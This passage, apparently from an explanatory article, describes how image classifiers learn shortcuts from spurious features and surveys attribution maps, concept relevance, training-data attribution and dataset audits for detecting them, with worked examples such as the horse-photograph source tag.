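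Invariance to colour might help a network recognise cars of any colour, but it would make red cars harder to tell from yellow ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of loss with rotation in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained networks on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs, froze the networks, and then trained one linear head to recognise objects and another to tell which of four orientations a photograph was in.

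| Training method | Which way up | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alterations | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Rotation added | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Rotation added, with separate output spaces | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation removed much of the information about orientation, though the 43.3% accuracy is still well above the 25% expected by chance. It did not improve object classification. Xiao and colleagues' method, the third, gives a shared network several output spaces. One is invariant to every alteration, and each of the others stays sensitive to a single alteration. The shared part must therefore keep information about the alterations, which a head for a new target can use.

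Keeping more information also gives a head more chances to take shortcuts. In another comparison by Xiao and colleagues, adding the texture-sensitive space to the invariant one raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.5% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 48.0% to 44.1% on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. They attribute the drop to the head's reliance on texture.

The city faces the same choice. It could train a shared network on pairs of photographs, one with the cars and one with them digitally erased, so that the representation ignores cars. This would remove the tree head's shortcut, but also the core feature that the parking head needs.

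### Networks pretrained for any target

Developers often download a pretrained network and add only their own head. The people who trained the network did not know what target it would be used for, so they could not decide what counted as evidence for that target. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines how such networks come to represent two images as similar.

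One of their tests used PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images without labels for any particular diagnosis. They added a head to detect COVID-19 and trained it on a mixture of two collections. The larger had 2,597 chest X-rays, none showing COVID-19, and the smaller had 535 X-rays from many sources, some with the disease and some without. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier correctly labeled every test image from the larger collection but gave a false alarm on 40% of the disease-free images from the smaller one. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images in the representation to text printed on the X-rays.

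They found related faults in general-purpose networks. The image-and-text model CLIP represented photographs of two garbage trucks as similar partly because both contained a logo. When the researchers added a classification head for types of truck to CLIP, pasting a logo onto every image lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two networks that learned by matching altered copies of the same photograph, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly to the fish. On fish photographs that all contained people, rebalanced between classes, their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6%, respectively. Photographs with people might be harder to classify, but a network trained with labels was generally more stable across these tests.

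Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the emphasis on people to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both cropped copies, so the network can match the copies by recognising the person. Training suppressed information about the fish that a later classifier needed, which is the opposite of what happened with the cars in the tree network. Any fish classifier built on this network is therefore more likely to depend on whatever appears with the fish.

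Some systems judge images by overall similarity and have no trained head that could learn to ignore irrelevant content, so most of the content they retain affects their output. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph with photographs of faultless products and flags large differences. The comparison includes every pixel, and so also fine-grained noise in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing images, which removes that noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

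More recent work finds traces of patients' sex, age and race in many pretrained networks, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detection methods to seven networks, some general and some medical, on one collection of chest X-rays. Six to eight methods detected sex, and six or seven detected age and race. But three of the 13 also gave positive results on every artificial dataset that contained no such information. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex, and three or four detected age and race. On a second collection, with four networks, no attribute was detected by more than three of the ten.

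Pretraining can also reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs that also contained a shortcut. A network that started from random weights relied on the shortcut, while the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animals. This is better evidence for the benefit of pretraining than the earlier comparison between dog breeds and red squares, because the task and the network design stayed the same. However, ImageNet's labels include cats and dogs, so the pretrained network had already learned the core feature. Pretraining might help less when the network has not already learned the target's core feature.

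### Where spurious features sit among the neurons

A probe reads the whole representation at once. To look at its individual numbers, each the output of one unit or neuron, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, devised the neuron spurious score. They use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute to a neuron's output, and compare the highlighted area with an outline of the spurious feature:

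score = average over images of (highlighted area inside the outline ÷ total highlighted area)

If a neuron in the tree network highlights 200 pixels of a photograph and 150 of them lie on cars, it scores 0.75 for that photograph.

They applied the score to a skin lesion classifier. Nearly half of the benign training images contained a coloured patch, which doctors use for calibration, and none of the malignant ones did. When they pasted patches onto malignant test images, a standard network identified only 37% of the images as malignant.

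Neuron scores in that network ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons below 0.2 responded mainly to the lesion, those above 0.7 mainly to the patch, and those in between to one or the other depending on the image. Disconnecting the neurons above 0.7 from the head raised accuracy on the worst group only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised it to 71%, but the average score of the neurons still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The retrained classifier still used neurons that respond to the patch, but combined them in a way that hurt accuracy less.

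Because of the mixed neurons, removing the patch's influence also reduces accuracy on some images. In another experiment, Le and colleagues cut the connections that seemed to encode the patch throughout the network. The patch then made little difference to accuracy within either class, as they intended. But accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the same connections had also helped to recognise cancer.

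The pattern depends on the type of network. In a vision transformer, a design that lets every part of the image influence every other part from the first layer, the average score was only 0.23 and no clear set of patch neurons emerged. The transformer still did worse than the standard network on malignant images with patches, identifying 16% of them, so a low score does not prove that a classifier does not use the spurious feature.

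The score also requires a feature with an outline, which a colour cast over the whole image does not have. Cars have an outline, but they can also affect pixels outside it. For example, a neuron that responds to the glare cars cast on the leaves would score close to zero for cars.

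## Computing an attribution map for each target

A successful probe for cars leaves open whether the tree head uses them. An attribution map addresses that question one photograph at a time. It gives each pixel or region a score that is meant to show how much it contributed to one output of the classifier, and developers usually view it as a heatmap laid over the photograph. To check the tree classifier on a street photograph, they would:

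1. Choose the output to explain, such as the tree head's score.
2. Compute the map for that output.
3. Outline the content that the target permits, such as trunks, branches and leaves.
4. Add up the attribution outside the outlines and divide it by the total for the photograph.

For the parking target, they need a second map of the same photograph, and they outline the cars instead. Each map explains only one output, so one map is not enough to judge a network with several heads.

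In step 1, the map can be computed for either a label's raw score or its probability. Many classifiers convert the raw scores for all their labels into probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for one label lowers the probability of the others. A map of the probability for "trees" may therefore give negative attribution to content that only supports another label.

### Two heads and one photograph

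Suppose a network reduces a photograph to a tree signal and a car signal, and both equal 1. The tree head computes 1 × tree + 2 × car, and the parking head computes 3 × car.

| Head | From trees | From cars | Score | Cars' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Parking | 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Cars account for two-thirds of the tree score, which is a warning sign because the city ruled them out as evidence for trees. They account for all of the parking score, as they should. These shares are exact in this small model, but in a real network they depend on the attribution method and its settings. A suspicious map is therefore a reason to test the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is faulty.

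A large region can collect a large share just by covering many pixels. Density corrects for this:

density = (attribution on the region ÷ total attribution) × (area of the photograph ÷ area of the region)

If the cars fill 20% of the pixels, their density for the tree target is 0.67 / 0.20, or about 3.3 times the image average. Share and density can rank regions differently. A watermark with 10% of the attribution on 1% of the pixels has a density of 10, while a sky with 30% of the attribution on 60% of the pixels has a density of 0.5.

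In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this measure to follow networks as they learned Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Density rose first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 rounds of training, it also rose on the tunnels that the networks had begun to dig through the sides of the wall.

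### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the chosen score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. At each step, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

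*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution to neuron *j* of neuron *i* in the layer below, often the output of neuron *i* multiplied by the connecting weight. The outer sum is there because neuron *i* may feed several neurons.

In the street example, the tree score of 3 splits into 1 for the tree signal and 2 for the car signal. If three pixels contributed 5, 3 and 2 to the car signal, they receive 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the pixel scores add up to the output:

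Σₚ *R*ₚ = score

Because the pixels' relevance values sum to the score, developers can add up the values in any region and state the result as a share of the score. They repeat the procedure for each target. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, describes each value as evidence for or against one particular class.

If *z* is defined as the pixel's value times a weight, a black pixel, whose value is 0, receives no relevance even if the network depends on it being black. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with the black backgrounds of video games. For the lowest layer, they switched to a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Another option, the flat rule, spreads relevance evenly over all the inputs, which makes the map coarser.

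A more basic objection is that LRP's attributions depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions from LRP. They consider this a flaw because two training runs could produce networks that compute the same function in different ways.

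### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network instead of going back to the pixels. In a convolutional network, the most common design for images when the method appeared, each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records where in the photograph some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each channel *k*:

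*w*ₖ = average over grid cells of ∂score/∂*A*ₖ

The derivative measures how much the chosen score would rise if the channel's value *A*ₖ in that cell rose slightly. The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ)

If one channel detected trees and another detected cars, the tree head in the example would give the car channel twice the weight of the tree channel, and the parking head would give weight only to the car channel. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for the label "boxer".

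Some older methods produce much the same map for every label, so they are no use for comparing a tree head with a parking head. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 people maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. People answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% of the time when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

The choice of layer determines how fine the map is. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A distant car and the tree trunk beside it may fall into the same cell, and the map can't separate them. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but they respond to local detail such as edges. In their tests, maps from these layers located the object less accurately.

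Selvaraju and colleagues also measured the effect of dropping negative values, using boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The maps located the object wrongly 60% of the time with the standard formula and 75% of the time when negative values were kept. Using the absolute values of the derivatives lowered the error rate to 58%, but most of these photographs contain only one class, so a map that mixes classes barely raises the error rate. The test also counts it as an error when a map misses the object, though a map should miss the object if the classifier relies on the background.

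Grad-CAM exposed a shortcut in a network trained on photographs from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of photographs per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

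### Integrated gradients

A gradient shows how the score would respond to a slight change in a pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a score rises with the car signal up to a maximum of 1, and the signal in a photograph is 2. A slight change in the signal leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would be 0 without the cars.

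Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, compares the photograph with a baseline, an image meant to contain no evidence. It follows a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the photograph *x* and accumulates the gradients on the way:

attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

*F* is the chosen output and *α* is the fraction of the path travelled, from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the signal, 2, gives the cars an attribution of 1, the full score.

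The exact attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at a series of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

The baseline can change the conclusion. With a baseline where both signals are 0, cars receive 67% of the tree score, as before. If the baseline were a grey image in which the car signal was 0.5, the cars would receive 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as the trees, and their share would fall to 50%. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, provided its score is close to zero. But a pixel that matches the baseline always receives zero, so with a black baseline, the pure black parts of a car receive no attribution.

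In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients. They set a network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. The network counted pixels of certain colours on a nearly black background. Integrated gradients failed the accuracy test with a pure black baseline and passed with the true background colour, though the two baselines differed by only 20 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

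Even with a suitable baseline, integrated gradients can miss a dependence on cars. Suppose a classifier's tree score is the smaller of the tree signal and the car signal, so a positive score requires both. If the tree signal is 1 and the car signal is 3, the tree signal is smaller all along the path, and integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the trees, even though the score would be 0 without the cars. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare integrated gradients with Shapley–Shubik attribution, which averages over the orders in which the features could be added and gives each feature half the score. They regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

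They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of requirements that do single it out. These requirements apply to the method once someone has picked a baseline.

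### Positive, negative and absolute attribution

Step 4 of the procedure is simple when all the attribution is positive, but harder when some is negative, as with a classifier that uses cars to correct for glare. For the treeless street in the earlier glare example, the tree score was the leaf region's brightness minus the car region's, or 3 − 2 = 1, so the cars have negative attribution for "trees".

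One family of LRP rules divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately, then multiplies the two parts by chosen numbers *α* and *β* that add up to 1. For the treeless street, the results are:

| LRP rule | Leaves | Cars | Cars' share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 40% |
| *α* = 2, *β* = −1 | 2 | −1 | 33% |
| *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

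All three rows describe the same model and photograph, and each row's values add up to the score of 1. With the basic rule, the cars' signed share would be −200%, which is hard to interpret. Adding signed values can also hide a dependence, because a car with +2 on its windows and −2 on its wheels has a total of zero.

If the concern is that cars make the classifier answer "trees", the relevant measure is positive attribution on cars. Absolute attribution shows any use of cars, including the correction for glare that the city permits. Grad-CAM shows only positive attribution.

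The signs may be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, the DeepSHAP method found the relevant pixels but often marked evidence for a label as evidence against it, or the reverse. On real photographs, it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Only the absolute values are of much use with a method like this.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known shortcut that attribution maps have exposed involves horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns across the image. The two were almost equally good at picking out horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right photographs above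 the rest, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

In the LRP maps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but for some photographs most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing.

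When the researchers then removed the tag from the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The classifier also succeeded on the other four-fifths of the horse photographs, which did not have the tag. Many of those showed riding competitions, and the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

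Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifiers across all 20 classes using a ratio. They averaged relevance over the pixels where it was positive, then divided the average outside the object's box by the average inside it. In the two-head example, if trees fill 30% of the photograph and cars 20%, this ratio for the tree target is (2 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.3) = 3. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the neural network, but the network's ratios were high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in the same rooms.

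The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier computed separate features for different parts of the image, which made it easy to exploit a tag that always appeared in the same area. The neural network had trained on ImageNet, whose labels include zebras and sorrel horses, so it could already recognise similar animals.

### Maps of single concepts

An attribution map shows where the evidence for a target is, but not whether the colour, texture or shape of those pixels mattered. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiles in portraits that all had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. Their maps gave bold watermarks positive relevance for "smiling" and negative relevance for "not smiling". A heatmap of a single portrait would show where the watermark was, but not that its boldness was the cue.

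*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that separates the evidence by channel. Concept relevance propagation runs LRP from the chosen output back through the network, but at one layer it sets the relevance to zero in all but the selected channels. The resulting map shows where the pattern those channels respond to appears in the image, and the sum of the map's values shows how much that pattern contributed to the score.

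To find out what a channel represents, the researchers collect the images in which it was most relevant to the chosen output. Picking the images that activate it most strongly is less reliable, because a channel can be active without affecting that output.

They applied the method to a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with spotted plumage. An ordinary map highlighted the bird's head, as such maps did for almost every species. The concept maps separated a red spot and black eyes on the head from dots on the body, and the dots contributed most to the answer.

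In the tree classifier, one channel might respond to wheels and another to the glare from bodywork. A separate map for each channel could then show whether the tree head uses cars as evidence for trees or only corrects for their glare. This depends on each channel having one clear meaning. Achtibat and colleagues named the concepts using their own judgment of the example images, and the mixed neurons that Le and colleagues found in the skin lesion classifier would be hard to name.

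### Tracing a prediction to the training photographs

A shortcut can also cause an error when the spurious feature is absent. Suppose the classifier answers "no trees" for a street with trees but no cars. The photograph has no car pixels for an attribution map to highlight.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cause in the training photographs instead. Their method first measures how far a training photograph and a test photograph pull the network's weights in the same direction:

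influence = cos(*g*_train, *g*_test)

Each *g* is the gradient of one photograph's loss with respect to the weights. If the influence is positive, a small training step on the first photograph also reduces the loss on the second; if it is negative, the step increases that loss. The method then calculates how sensitive the influence is to each pixel of the first photograph, which gives the attribution map.

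The new method was tested on a network that distinguished sheep from cows, after a red square was added to the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The new method identified training photographs of sheep with red squares as the most influential, and its map highlighted the square.

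These maps depend on the test photograph as well as the training photograph. When a training photograph contained a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most for a test photograph of a person, and the dog's region for a test photograph of a dog.

Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels had the predicted effect. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training photograph, replaced the others with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step. Across 1,000 pairs of photographs, the loss on the test photograph fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear. The method needs the original training photographs, which a developer who downloaded a pretrained network may not have.

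### Features with no location

Some spurious features affect the whole photograph. According to *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), the time of day or artificial light can change the brightness, errors in converting between colour formats can shift the hue, and lossy compression can add noise. If one photographer photographed the leafy districts with a camera that added a blue cast, a network could use the cast to predict trees.

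No outline can separate that evidence from the trees. If the network measured the cast evenly over a photograph in which trees fill 30% of the pixels, 70% of the attribution would lie outside the trees, but the density would be 1 everywhere, so no object would stand out. If it measured the cast only on the leaves, all the attribution would lie inside the permitted region and the map would look perfect.

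*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compares visible and diffuse features. The researchers trained networks to judge bone age from medical images, with one of several spurious features added to the "pre-puberty" class. The maps revealed a hospital's tag, typically scoring above 0.65 on a measure of how well they did so. But none of the methods reliably indicated that the network depended on a blurred background.

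Even legitimate evidence sometimes has no clear location. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that heatmaps did not localise the evidence that an image was AI-generated, because that evidence is a statistical property of texture spread across the picture.

Delzer and Bender point out that colour cast and background texture are especially hard to assess when they overlap. Deeper layers may represent the two in separate channels, so relevance scores for those channels can distinguish them even though they share the same pixels. Software can compare these scores across many photographs, although they do not form a heatmap that a person can read.

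## Searching a whole dataset for suspect features

An attribution map explains one prediction. To find a shortcut with it, a developer has to pick a photograph that reveals the shortcut and then notice the odd region, and the tag on the horse photographs escaped notice for almost a decade. Other methods search a whole dataset. They differ in what they need:

| Search | Labels needed besides the target | Access to the classifier | What people have to examine |
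|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of recorded attributes | A value of each attribute for every photograph | None | A ranked list of attributes |
| Clustering of attribution maps | None | Enough to compute the maps | A few maps from each cluster |
| Inspection of internal features | None | None, if another network supplies the features | Five or ten features per class |
| Ranking by a spurious feature | None, once people have marked the features | Its answers only | The two ends of each ranking |
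| Comparison of region rankings | The suspect attribute for every photograph | Enough to compute the maps | One map for the whole dataset |
| Removal of image patches | A box around the object | The ability to leave patches out of the input | The photographs with the highest scores |

### Auditing the data before training

The easiest way to search is to count objects. The city could run a ready-made object detector over its 1,000 photographs and compare how often each kind of object appears on streets with and without trees. Cars would stand out, since they appear on 90% of the streets with trees and 10% of the others. A detector finds only the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, so the city should also make the same comparison for whatever its records contain, such as the date, the camera and the photographer.

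Mutual information turns each comparison into a single number, which researchers who audit datasets call the attribute's utility:

utility = *H*(label) − *H*(label | attribute)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Half of the streets have trees, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing whether there are cars reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the utility of cars is 0.53.

The utility score can understate how well a rare feature predicts the label. If a fifth of the photographs of streets with trees had a watermark and no other photographs did, the watermark's utility would be only 0.11 bits, even though every photograph with the watermark shows trees. The tag on the horse photographs was also rare but predictive, so developers should look at the counts as well as the score.

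An attribute also has to leave some trace in the image before a classifier can use it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure this as detectability. Their tool, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the study has appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. An audit has four steps:

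1. Compute the utility of every recorded attribute from the labels and records.
2. Train a network to predict each attribute from the images, holding back one part of the dataset at a time until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
3. Compute the mutual information between the attribute and its predictions. This is the detectability.
4. Have someone who knows the subject decide whether the attributes that score high on both measures are legitimate evidence.

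Like a linear probe, a network in step 2 could "detect" cars by recognising trees. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated this by giving unaltered skin photographs random labels for a nonexistent artifact. The labels were correlated to some degree with the diagnosis. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the labels well above chance because they could recognise the diagnosis. After the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the predictions contained no detectable information about the labels.

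As with probes, the remedy is to analyze streets with trees and streets without them separately. This suits a label for something that shapes the image, as trees do, but it can mislead when the label is a consequence of what the data record. Suppose that injuries and a disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at deaths creates an association that doesn't exist among patients in general. Drenkow and colleagues therefore don't separate the data by label in such cases.

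Pavlak and colleagues tested the audit by adding real artifacts to the skin photographs, in 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association. The audit detected 32 and missed four, all involving very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers' performance. Among artifacts with the same utility, those that were easier to detect tended to do more damage.

Drenkow and colleagues then audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, for the target "malignant or benign". Both scores are on a scale where 1 is the maximum and 0 is what chance would produce:

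| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's size can reveal which camera or clinic it came from, even though size itself has nothing to do with cancer. The networks could detect the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. ICT&health describes how size can become linked to cancer when one clinic mainly sees patients at high risk of skin cancer, another sees ordinary patients, and the two use different cameras. The networks could also detect skin colour fairly easily, but it carried no information about the label in this collection, so they couldn't use it as a shortcut.

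A utility of 0.05 indicates a weak link. Two evenly split yes-or-no features with that utility would match in about 63% of images, compared with 50% by chance. To measure how much harm such a link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They tested each classifier on images where the mark kept its usual relation to the label and on images where the relation was reversed. At the utilities in the table, the reversal lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and a complete reversal is unlikely in practice.

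G-AUDIT also works on other kinds of data. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated only whether a measurement was missing.

This audit needs no classifier for the target, and adding a new target takes little extra work. If the city adds a parking target, it can reuse the attribute predictions and recompute the scores with the new labels. But the audit can only rank recorded attributes. It also scores them one at a time, so a suppressor such as glare has a utility of zero and drops to the bottom of the list, however much the classifier uses it.

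An attribute that ranks low can still mislead a classifier. In an audit of another skin-image dataset, Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source first, skin colour second, rulers third and ink markings on the skin fourth. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a different system that learned to associate such markings with cancer and gave 40% more false alarms when they were present.

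### Clustering attribution maps

Once a classifier exists, developers can search its attribution maps for recurring patterns, including patterns that no record mentions. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method for this, spectral relevance analysis, in the work that exposed the horse tag. It sorts the maps for one class into groups so that people only have to look at a few from each:

1. Compute an attribution map for every photograph of the class, and shrink the maps to the same small size.
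2. Build a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have a strong link. Write *W* for the table of link strengths.
3. Add up the links of each map, put the totals on the diagonal of a table *D*, and compute the graph's Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*.
4. Find the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each map a few coordinates, called an embedding, in which strongly linked maps lie close together.
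5. Group the maps by their coordinates with a standard clustering procedure.
6. Look at examples from each cluster and decide what the classifier was using.

The number of Laplacian eigenvalues close to zero indicates how many clusters the maps form. Suppose the tree classifier produces six maps, three with relevance on trees and three with relevance on cars. Every pair within a trio is joined by a link of strength 1, and a single link of strength 0.1 joins the two trios. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. Two are close to zero and the other four are much larger, which indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.06 gives the tree maps coordinates of about 0.4 and the car maps about −0.4, so a cut at zero separates them.

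For the horse classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters of maps. The maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other signs of riding competitions. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The tag formed two clusters, which points to a weakness of the method. It compares maps position by position, so the same feature in a different place looks like a different strategy. A tag in a fixed corner is easy to find this way, but parked cars could be on either side of the street and at any distance, so their maps might be scattered across many clusters. If the classifier relied on cars in nearly every photograph, there might also be no cluster that stands out. The analysis also can't find features that the maps fail to localise, such as a colour cast.

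### Inspecting internal features class by class

Another approach examines a network's units instead of its maps. This avoids the problem with position, because a unit that responds to cars does so wherever they appear in the image.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with small alterations designed to mislead it. The units of such "robust" networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. This network's last layer before the decision has 2,048 units, too many to check for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers ranked them by importance:

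importance of a unit for a class = its average output on images predicted as that class × its weight for that class

They chose 232 classes and took the five most important units for each, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs. For every pair, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the areas it responded to, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern that activated it. Five workers judged whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority judged the feature spurious in 160 pairs, affecting 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

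Earlier methods looked for units that were active when the classifier made mistakes. Singla and Feizi avoided this because a search through errors misses a spurious feature that produces correct answers.

Each judgement also applied to many images that the workers had not seen. For each of the 160 spurious features, the researchers took the 65 images of the class that most activated the unit and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 features (95%), a majority agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing, so the researchers could mark the features in thousands of images without further labelling.

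To see whether an ordinary network also depended on these features, the researchers added noise to the marked areas. The network was 95.4% accurate on drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious features, such as water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature.

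Five units per class are probably too few. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than near the top, so others are likely to appear further down the ranking. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss features with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race, because heatmaps cannot show them.

### Neural principal components

Units are awkward to inspect one at a time when one unit responds to several things or several units respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for combinations of units that vary together within a class. For each training image of the class, they multiply each unit's output by its weight to get its contribution to the class score. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these contributions vary most between the images.

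Suppose that one unit in the tree network responds to wheels and another to bodywork, and that both contribute to the tree score. On a street full of cars, each contributes 1 more than average. Because the two rise and fall together, the analysis finds a component that weights them equally, with a direction of (0.71, 0.71). The component's contribution to the score is

α = (sum of the direction's entries) × (projection of the photograph onto the direction)

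which here is 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, the extra amount that the two units add between them. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up to the class score exactly.

The researchers applied this to a robust network with 2,048 units. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. If a generated image showed a bird feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was probably harmful in their sense, meaning that it could trigger the label alone.

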